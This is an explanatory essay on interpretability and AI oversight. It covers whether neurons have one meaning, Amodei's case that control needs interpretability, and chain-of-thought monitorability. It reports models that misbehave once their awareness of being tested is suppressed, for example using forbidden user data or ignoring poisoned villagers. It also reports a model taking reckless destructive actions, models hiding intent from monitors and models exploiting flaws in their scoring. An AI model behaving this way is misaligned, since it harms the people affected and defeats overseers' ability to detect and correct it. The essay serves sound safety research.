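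Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had neurons for broader concepts. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Superposition would suggest that the small versions should instead have more arbitrary mixtures, because they have less room.

He proposes recursive generalisation to explain the neurons that still seem to have several meanings. During training, a neuron starts with one concept, then adds others that extend it, and later adds more that extend those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These meanings might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but following its training could show how each led to the next.

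Some neurons also seem to respond to unrelated things only because the observer is missing information. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He took it for an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them. Cammarata now thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as "control flow", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. On this view, researchers should ask which signals a neuron lets through to the rest of the network.

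Theory partly supports him. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) models a world in which only a few distinct concepts are present at any moment. If there are enough neurons and their activations can't be negative, the best possible code assigns individual neurons to individual concepts. If there are too few neurons, it spreads concepts across them, much as superposition predicts. Neurons that each represent one concept are therefore unsurprising in principle, but it is unclear whether a large language model has enough neurons for this, since nobody has a list of the concepts it uses.

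### What the percentages count

The essay's most quoted numbers are about language models, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Model | Date | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | Roughly 90% |

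Cammarata himself started the 2023 project at OpenAI. A language model wrote a short description of each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. The figure of well under 1% came from stricter cut-offs than the one in the table.

The 70% figure that Hindustan Times reports is for the same model. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the sample size is not a serious problem. But the two figures use different standards, since a neuron can have one main meaning even if nobody can describe it well enough to predict its activations. The rise from 1.7% to 70% therefore reflects both the change in standard and modern AI tools, which help researchers understand more of an old network.

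The 90% figure also uses a different model and a different unit. The model is Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its neurons can take large positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each direction separately, as a "pole". A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two clean poles. thezvi admires the essay but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

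Besides the 90% with one main job, the audit of Qwen3-32B put about 7% of poles down as having two related jobs, and 2–4% as not yet understood. Alibaba's published configuration gives the model 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each:

64 × 25,600 = 1,638,400 neurons, or 3,276,800 poles

That leaves between about 66,000 and 131,000 poles unexplained. At ten minutes each, a person working full-time would need five to eleven years to look at them all, and might not make sense of any. Labelling the whole model at that speed would take more than 270 years.

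That is why AI agents are so important to Cammarata's programme. An agent can form a hypothesis about a neuron, write text to test it and revise the description. A company can run many agents at once, which makes it practical to label every neuron in a model. But people then depend on one AI system's descriptions of another, and can check only a small sample themselves.

Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. He says the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and whether these count as one thing or three is partly subjective.

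### The technical paper

The technical paper promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each word.

The team first tested how much of the activity matters by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%, so a reader who ignores the weak activations misses fairly little on average. But Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders is also relevant here. A capable model's loss is already low, and even a small rise can undo an improvement that took a lot of computing power.

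Next they traced what drives each neuron and what its output does later in the network, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. This is better evidence than a person's sense that two meanings are related, because it is based on how the network uses the neuron.

Finally, agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and the team tested what those descriptions could predict. A judge model using only a description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the team switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

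An accuracy of 95% is less impressive for a neuron that is rarely active. Suppose a neuron responds to 1 passage in 100, and the judge misjudges 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron but wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about one flag in six would be right. The ability to write new text that activates a neuron is harder to dismiss, because a vague description would be little help in writing it.

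Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they represent more than one thing. The paper makes a good case that neurons are worth studying directly, but it does not confirm the 90% figure, which comes from a different kind of audit of a different model.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in this dispute. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and its business depends on interpretability being both useful and achievable. It has promoted other methods before. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* described its work with a sparse autoencoder, and Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* credited the company with breakthroughs in "resolving superposition" by such means. Goodfire now doubts the problem it said it was solving, which shows some willingness to change its mind, but people outside the company still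 need to test its claims.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), an outside study, found that many transcoder features were effectively single neurons. The strongest neuron activations accounted for most of the model's computation and were about as easy to interpret as the transcoder's features. But the transcoders also represented many concepts that no single neuron did. The set of these extra features changed from one training run to the next, so some may reflect the transcoder method more than the model.

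### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks that it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

Hyperdimensional imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and suggests that the model might have grouped them because Italy produces them all. The example is meant to support Cammarata, but it also shows how easily a determined observer can invent a concept that unites almost any set of things. The Italian explanation could be tested with parmesan and Vespas, which should activate the neuron, and Japanese sports cars, which shouldn't.

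Cammarata replies that the exact score matters little, and that the reason things share a neuron matters much more. He also says that when he investigates a neuron's supposedly unrelated functions, the tool is usually at fault. One tool assigned unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron because it examined only earlier words, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. This is a reasonable defence of his theory of how neurons develop, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the 90% figure to measure how well people understand a model, because that figure depends entirely on the standard used.

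inneratom-ai, the outside group behind a reply posted in late November, says it is working on a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

### From labelled neurons to behaviour

Nanda's other objection is that even correct labels might leave out something important. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks that together form part of a plan to take over the world. Neither label would reveal the plan. Even if agents labeled every neuron, they could not examine every combination, because Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons can form about 1.3 trillion pairs and a plan could involve many more than two neurons.

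Cammarata expects understanding to build on itself, as in a jigsaw puzzle. Each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, so it may be easier to understand the whole network than to pick out one worrying part. He doubts that a model has a single component for something as broad as deception, and would rather map the smaller mechanisms that contribute to it. Researchers would not need to check every combination if they could follow the ones the network uses. This is a sensible way to do research, but it does not provide the guarantee Nanda is asking for, because a dangerous combination that occurs only in rare circumstances would be absent from the data that researchers used to make the map.

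testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, presses a related point about which texts Goodfire used. The original purpose of this research was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, so good results on familiar text are not enough. The post asks for tests on nonsense, on malicious prompts, and on patterns that a model has to learn within a single conversation. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should help someone predict what the model will do better than just reading the prompt would. Predicting when a neuron will be active, as Tigges and colleagues do, falls short of that. Their descriptions would need to predict what the whole model does next.

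Neurons are also only part of a language model. Labels for neurons don't describe attention layers, which carry information from one word to another. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he expects researchers to need different tools for different parts. Goodfire has also argued that models often represent concepts as curved shapes spread over many dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats neurons, features, circuits and populations of neurons as compatible descriptions at different scales. Cammarata may therefore be right that most neurons are readable, even if neurons aren't the best level at which to explain every behaviour.

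Larger models bring a further difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons it had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them.

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
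|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

So even if each neuron in a larger model is easier to label, a full account of a single prediction gets longer. The group also found that Goodfire's test had left untouched one expert that is active for every word. When that expert is counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than the 7.8% Goodfire reported. This was the group's first post on the forum LessWrong, and other researchers have not yet checked the results. But the main comparison is simple to repeat because all the models are open.

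The best-known sceptic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. IBTimes UK reports that he responded with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions. thezvi interprets his response as slightly less pessimistic than before. Some OpenAI employees were far more enthusiastic, and one thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Several interpretability researchers described it as merely fine.

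Only the developers can settle the argument for the most capable models. Cammarata says his findings extend to models with trillions of parameters, but the one he names, Kimi K3, is open-weight. As testingthewaters points out, outsiders don't know whether the same techniques would work on the leading companies' models, whose architectures are secret.

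## Amodei's claim that control depends on interpretability

Being able to read neural networks matters most if people cannot control powerful AI without it. In his April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei came close to claiming that they cannot. Because he expected AI systems to become highly autonomous and central to the economy and national security, he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Many other researchers agree that looking inside models is useful but doubt that safety depends on it, and some expect it to achieve little.

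### The argument in four steps

Amodei does not set out a formal argument, but his reasoning amounts to this:

1. Developers grow AI models rather than design them, so a model can develop tendencies that nobody intended, including a tendency to deceive.
2. Good behaviour in tests does not separate a trustworthy model from one that behaves well only when someone is testing it.
3. Evidence from inside the model can separate them.
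4. So developers need reliable interpretability before they deploy very powerful systems.

Few researchers dispute that developers grow models rather than design them directly. Amodei adds that the resulting ignorance of how models work makes it hard to settle how dangerous AI is. When he wrote, experimenters had induced models to lie in artificial situations, but in his view nobody had solid evidence of a model scheming for power in ordinary use. He sympathised both with people who found the theoretical case for such scheming compelling and with those who found it laughable. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of decisive evidence.

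The claim about tests is partly a matter of logic. A test of any length cannot distinguish a trustworthy model from a dangerous one if both give the same answers to it. The difference would not matter if they also gave the same answers to every other question, so the worry is about a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. This is more likely if the model can recognise a test.

The case for internal evidence depends on a model's computations being harder to disguise than its answers. There is some reason to believe they are, since training rewards a model for its outputs and normally not for how its activations look to a researcher. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that developers hold back from training to check what a model has learned. He therefore advises developers to be very hesitant to train a model on the results of interpretability tools,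 because that could teach it to produce safe-looking results whether or not it was safe. Even consulting the results too often while adjusting the training would gradually make them a less reliable check.

The conclusion needs two further assumptions. The first is that a mistake about a very powerful system would be too dangerous to risk, which Amodei argues at length. The second is that only interpretability could tell the two kinds of model apart, and he is more cautious about this. He says in one footnote that interpretability is only one of several techniques for reducing risk. In another, he gives economies as an example of systems that people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail. So he claims that deploying very powerful AI in total ignorance of how it works would be reckless, and that each advance in interpretability improves the odds of a good outcome,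 which is somewhat weaker than claiming that control is impossible without interpretability.

### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

Five months after the essay, Anthropic ran into the problem with tests while preparing to release Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's existing tests put a model in situations that tempt it to misbehave, such as an opportunity for blackmail. The new model's rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, but the model also often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that also tested the model, could not rule out that the low rates of deception it measured were partly due to the model's awareness of being tested.

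Anthropic's researchers looked for the awareness inside the model. They compared the model's features at different stages of training and found that some had become much more active on these tempting prompts. One of them represented "fake or suspicious content". The researchers then used steering, which changes a model's activations while it is running:

a′ = a − αv

Here, a is the list of activations at some point in the network, v is the pattern that represents being in a test, and α sets how strongly to suppress it. Hua writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that some patterns for v came from a sparse autoencoder and others from pairs of nearly identical prompts, one of which called the scenario fiction and the other real. The difference between the activations on the two prompts gives a pattern for "this is fiction".

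With these patterns suppressed, the model mentioned being tested much less often and, in some versions of the experiment, misbehaved more. Google DeepMind puts the corrected rate at roughly 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes extracts that show the change. In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter in competition with others, and its data included 4.1 million samples of user data marked as not to be used. It normally left these samples out, citing users' privacy. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used them while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

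In another scenario, the model managed mining equipment in the Democratic Republic of Congo and discovered that toxic runoff was reaching villages downstream. It normally replied that this looked like a test and declined to continue. With the feature suppressed, it kept maximising production after a clinic reported 47 patients with acute poisoning.

These extracts are alarming, but the experiment did not reveal a secretly malicious model, since the steered model behaved at least about as well in every version as Anthropic's earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The results can also be explained without scheming. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

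Steering might also make a model less alert to suspicious content in general, and so worse at noticing that anything is wrong in real situations as well as staged ones. Anthropic partly addressed this by checking whether the features mattered without steering. Its researchers ran 100 tempting prompts ten times each and recorded the features' activity. Among the responses that did not mention a test, this activity predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. They had to use an earlier version of the model because the finished one mentioned being tested so often that too few other responses remained. The features therefore play some part in the model's natural good behaviour, but most of the variation has other causes.

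The experiment supports two of Amodei's premises. A perfect score had partly measured the model's ability to recognise a test, and evidence from inside the model exposed this. The experiment also shows that such evidence can be useful without a deep understanding of the model. Anthropic admitted that it did not know the mechanism behind the effect. According to Google DeepMind, the most effective pattern came from a single pair of prompts, even though the field had spent years on sparse autoencoders.

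Results from later models are less clear-cut. Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, released a few weeks after Sonnet 4.5, because the model recognised the tests so often. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that it did not trust the results to reflect behaviour in real situations. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's report on repeating the experiment in 2026. Suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on the rest. Anthropic suggested the innocent explanation that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots people trying to misuse it, and that it might do the same in real use. Suppression also reduced the model's mentions of tests more than its silent recognition of them. With Claude Opus 4.7,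 released in April 2026, suppression reportedly raised deceptive behaviour more sharply than in any earlier model.

Newer tools can detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes one, natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable descriptions and revealed unspoken awareness of tests during the audit of Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that this later model mentioned more often than its recent predecessors that it was being tested. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic still underestimates how often its models recognise tests.

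### How much an imperfect detector helps

A simple calculation shows how internal evidence can be valuable without proving that a model is safe. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a company has 1,000 models, and 100 of them have a hidden misalignment, meaning that they would act against their developer's intentions in some situation the company has not tested. All 1,000 pass the behavioural tests, because the misaligned ones detect the tests and behave as intended during them. A model that has passed is therefore still 10% likely to be misaligned, the same as before testing.

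The company then builds a detector that examines activations. It misses 20% of the misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of the trustworthy ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Trustworthy | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

If the detector stays silent, the chance that the model is misaligned is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

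The detector has reduced the risk by more than three quarters, though it makes many mistakes. If it raises an alarm, the chance of misalignment rises to 80 in 125, or 64%, which is a good reason to investigate the model but doesn't prove that anything is wrong with it.

A 2.3% risk might be acceptable for a writing assistant, but it would be far too high for a system that could cause a catastrophe. To reduce the risk to 0.1% with the same rate of false alarms, the detector would have to miss no more than about 0.9% of misaligned models.

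Adding a second detector of the same quality might help a lot or not at all. If the two made mistakes independently, a model that passed both would have about a 0.5% chance of being misaligned. If they made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 2.3%. A developer therefore gains most from methods that fail in different ways. The critique of the Opus 4.8 system card raises a related concern, that Anthropic relied largely on AI evaluators from the same family of models, which might share blind spots.

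In practice, nobody knows a detector's error rates, because nobody has a large collection of models known to be misaligned. Researchers can only build substitutes. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach on a larger scale, to 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked. An AI agent then audited the models with different sets of tools.

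Interpretability tools sometimes helped the agent, but it did best with black-box tools. This is some evidence against the view that behaviour cannot expose a deceptive model, though these models were far less able to deceive an auditor than the ones Amodei fears. How easily the agent found a behaviour also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted it. An error rate measured on implanted flaws may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for flaws that arise on their own.

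### One tool among several

In May 2025, shortly after Amodei's essay appeared, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explained why he no longer believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. He still thought that faking thoughts is probably harder for a model than faking answers. But he criticised people who argue this way, including his former self, for holding behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability.

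Nanda expects interpretability to keep missing things. Its tools leave errors, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their explanations against. He suspects that models contain some tidy mechanisms along with many messy, half-learned heuristics. An auditor could learn something from finding a mechanism for deception but could conclude little from not finding one, because it is unclear how much of a model one must understand to rule deception out. It might be 90% or 99.99%. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools could not read them. His rough standard for a highly reliable safeguard is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, whereas the detector in the example above would catch 80% of misaligned models.

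Someone replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. This would work in principle, but it is a long way off. Another participant estimated that existing explanations account for 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they try to explain.

Nanda recommends combining several imperfect safeguards. An overseer could have a second AI read the model's chain of thought, though GPT-6 Astra shows that this can become harder from one model to the next. The overseer could also edit the chain of thought so that the model acts as if it has already ruled out being tested, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies. Interpretability would contribute probes, which are simple formulas trained to recognise one concept in a model's activations. Probes need so little computation that a company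 can run them all the time and save more demanding checks for suspicious cases. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that probes are a boring technique that works. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarised Nanda's view as being that the field's original ambition is probably dead.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind acted on this view. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging its progress mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations. In December 2025, the team concluded that this measure had told it little about whether the method was useful. It had predicted, for example, that a detector built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly did not. The method was still good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team now chooses practical tasks that could show whether a method works,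 and tries the simplest methods first. Its account of the new approach uses the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as an example, and Nanda (2025) used it again in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Critics fear that this approach will neglect basic science. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* compares it to Newton or Darwin trying to predict what their theories would be good for before inventing them, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has to compete on each task with black-box methods that take fewer resources, so the research that survives will be whatever scores well, even if it does not help anyone understand the machine. These are good reasons to keep funding ambitious research, but they do not show that developers must wait for its results before deploying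 a powerful system.

Amodei has a better reply, which is that reading a chain of thought, questioning copies and setting traps all rely on what a model writes or does. A model that could deceive one of these methods might well deceive the others, so they could all miss the same models, like the two detectors with identical blind spots. Interpretability is more likely to fail in a different way. Nanda accepts that this makes it an important part of any combination of safeguards, but it still isn't reliable enough to work alone.

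### Explaining complex systems part by part

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that much of the field is pursuing the wrong goal. They say a large neural network is a complex system, whose behaviour arises from countless weak interactions among its parts. They note that psychologists do not explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of each neuron. People often can't explain their own decisions either. A driver who chose one parking space over the one next to it may have been influenced by too many small things to name.

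They add a version of Yampolskiy's compression argument. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a paragraph could explain how the model behaves, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

Their survey of earlier methods is discouraging. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a model's decision, but a 2020 study found that some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but it disappeared when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, Google DeepMind spent months tracing how its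 Chinchilla model did one task, but the parts it identified worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

Some of these objections can be answered. An explanation of one decision does not have to describe the whole model, just as a doctor can explain a broken arm without covering the rest of the body. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts describes technical progress as incredibly fast and success stories as increasingly common. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, the parts of a network are also much tidier than Hendrycks and Hiscott suppose. But the argument about unusual cases still stands, and it is most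 serious for Amodei's purpose, since a deceptive model might misbehave only in such cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but to start from patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. AI Frontiers reports that this approach has helped to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 was similar, especially the version based on a pair of prompts. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore object to one way of reading a model, which does little to weaken Amodei's premise about internal evidence. They also note that medical MRI, his favourite comparison, shows which regions of a brain are active but cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

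### Relying on things that nobody understands

A more general objection is that people safely use many things they don't understand. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. They relied on trials and experience, and a developer could do the same with AI.

This works for aspirin because a pill behaves the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. The comparison would also hold for an AI system too simple to recognise a test, but it weakens as models get better at telling tests from real use.

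Employees are a closer comparison. They know when a manager is watching, and companies trust them without scanning their brains. But an employer has a lifetime's experience of how people behave, can usually limit the harm one person could do, and can call the police. Developers have much less experience of each new model, and a company may run thousands of copies of it, which would all share any hidden flaw. The comparison does suggest a sensible alternative to complete understanding, which is to limit what a system can do until developers have more reason to trust it. Some researchers are also looking for safeguards that would hold even if nobody understood the model.

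### Finding a fault and fixing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, object that finding a flaw in a model does not fix it. If a company's interpretability tools showed beyond doubt that its model was plotting against it, the company would know that it had failed to build a trustworthy model, but not how to build one.

Training the model until the warning disappeared might remove the plot, or it might teach the model to plot in a way that the tools could not detect. Suppose the company in the earlier example retrained each of the 125 flagged models until the detector no longer flagged it, but this only hid the faults. All 1,000 models would then pass, though 100 would still be misaligned, and passing the detector would be no better evidence of alignment than passing a behavioural test. Amodei's advice against training on interpretability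 results is meant to prevent this, so he largely agrees with his critics on this point.

The best reply is that detection helps even if nobody can repair the model. A company that knows its model is plotting can refuse to deploy it, and stopping a system is part of controlling it. Researchers might also learn how the fault arose. Anthropic, for instance, saw that certain features became more active during Sonnet 4.5's training, which gave it a place to start looking for the cause. And clear evidence might persuade other companies and governments to act.

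Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that one company's restraint achieves little if a competitor builds the same thing. Amodei is not very optimistic about slowing the AI market either. He compares it to stopping a freight train with one's toe, and thinks truly compelling evidence of danger would make a slowdown "just barely possible".

### The 2027 goal

In April 2025, Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose advanced AI within five to ten years. But he also thought that the powerful systems it was meant for could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. To gain time, he recommended more research and tighter American controls on chip exports to China. With the controls, democracies might keep a lead of a year or two and could use part of it to make interpretability more dependable. For Anthropic, he set a nearer goal, that by 2027 "interpretability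 can reliably detect most model problems".

He did not say how anyone would tell whether the company had met it. Nobody has a full list of a model's problems, so nobody can work out what share of them the tools detect. Anthropic's published audits do show that it uses the tools regularly. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes three kinds of interpretability method as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Such tools can also clarify what behaviour alone would leave uncertain. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, also covers a model called Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The model's internal activity indicated that it was aware of overstepping at the time, which makes a simple mistake less likely. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment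 properties.

These findings concern individual problems and do not show how many others the tools missed. Meanwhile, models are becoming harder to check. The earlier assessment *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* said that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, and needed AI help only because the records were sometimes long. By September 2026, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger was warning that auditing had become much harder. Axios quotes him citing interpretability as an example of the new techniques auditors would need "if we want to keep up". Anthropic, which has the most ambitious goal for interpretability, therefore still needed better tools a few months before 2027.

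## GPT-6 Astra: a model whose written reasoning became harder to monitor

Anthropic has put much of its hope in interpretability, while OpenAI has relied mainly on reading its models' chains of thought (CoT) to check whether their good behaviour carries over to new situations. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls this the company's "primary bet" but warns that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". Three days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

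### Why written reasoning can reveal intentions

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to good final answers. If the developer scores only the answers, a plan to cheat would lower the model's reward if it appeared in the answer, but not if it appeared only in the chain of thought. The chain of thought may therefore contain intentions that the answer conceals.

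In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations argued for monitoring models' written reasoning. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), argued that models write out their reasoning partly because they have to and partly because they tend to.

They have to because of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. Each token passes through the layers once, from first to last, and a later layer cannot send its result back to an earlier one. A model with 100 layers can therefore take only about 100 steps in a row before it produces a token. To reason for longer, it has to write something down and read it back, much as people do with long multiplication. If it writes 2,000 tokens, the longest possible chain of steps grows to roughly

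100 × 2,000 = 200,000

so a hard enough task forces some of the reasoning into the text.

Models also write out reasoning they could have done silently. Researchers have seen them write "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how their work was scored. But this habit is a weaker basis for safety, because it can change from one model to the next.

Even when a task requires written reasoning, the text doesn't have to include the incriminating part. An employee planning to steal from the till may need to work out the shift rota on paper, but he doesn't need to write down why he wants it. Some harmful acts, such as deleting a database with a single command, also take no planning.

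Korbak and colleagues warned that even this imperfect view could disappear. More reinforcement learning might make the text drift away from readable English, since nothing rewards readability. New architectures might let models reason for longer without writing. Developers might also start scoring the chain of thought itself, to make it shorter or more polite. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already described an experiment in which researchers penalised "bad thoughts" in the chain of thought. Most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent.

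The July 2025 paper recommended that developers build good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model. The paper also recommended that companies choosing an architecture with less readable reasoning explain why in the system card. But it said a small loss of monitorability could be worth a large gain in alignment. It made no recommendation on whether to show users the chain of thought, because companies that did so might train the reasoning to look safe for fear of embarrassment.

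### Putting a number on monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of tests in the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, which it summarises in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In each test, one model does a task. A second model, the monitor, then answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers already know the right answer.

Intervention tests change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint to an exam question, and check whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem, and check whether the monitor can identify the method the model used. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can detect facts about the result that the researchers can verify independently, such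 as whether a program only appears to solve the problem.

The score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cheating runs, say, that the monitor correctly flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of honest runs that it correctly passes. OpenAI calls the score g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of the two rates, which is simply their product:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

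Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 1,000 runs. The monitor flags 40 of those 50 and passes 855 of the 950 honest runs:

g-mean² = (40/50) × (855/950) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

A monitor that never flagged anything would classify about 95% of these runs correctly but score zero, as would one that flagged everything. One that flagged runs at random half the time would score about 0.25. If the model's reasoning became vaguer and the monitor caught only 20 of the 50 cheating runs, with no change in false alarms, the score would fall to 0.36.

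Most leading models of late 2025 were fairly easy to monitor by this measure. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor, and reading the chain of thought worked far better than watching only actions and final answers. However, monitorability was very low on a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no meaningful decline, though it warned that much larger runs might turn out differently.

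OpenAI later released data and code for the tests and added results to the system cards of several earlier models. These steps partly met the first two requests of the July 2025 paper.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a cheaper method, in which any capable language model grades a chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning that the answer depended on). The distinction is useful because a clear chain of thought can still leave out important reasoning.

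Another worry is that a model might control what its chain of thought reveals. In early 2026 this still seemed remote, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the lack of control as reassuring. Researchers test for this control by giving models ordinary problems along with instructions about the reasoning text, such as to use only lower-case letters. A model that can't follow such a simple instruction probably can't censor its reasoning.

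### What changed with Astra

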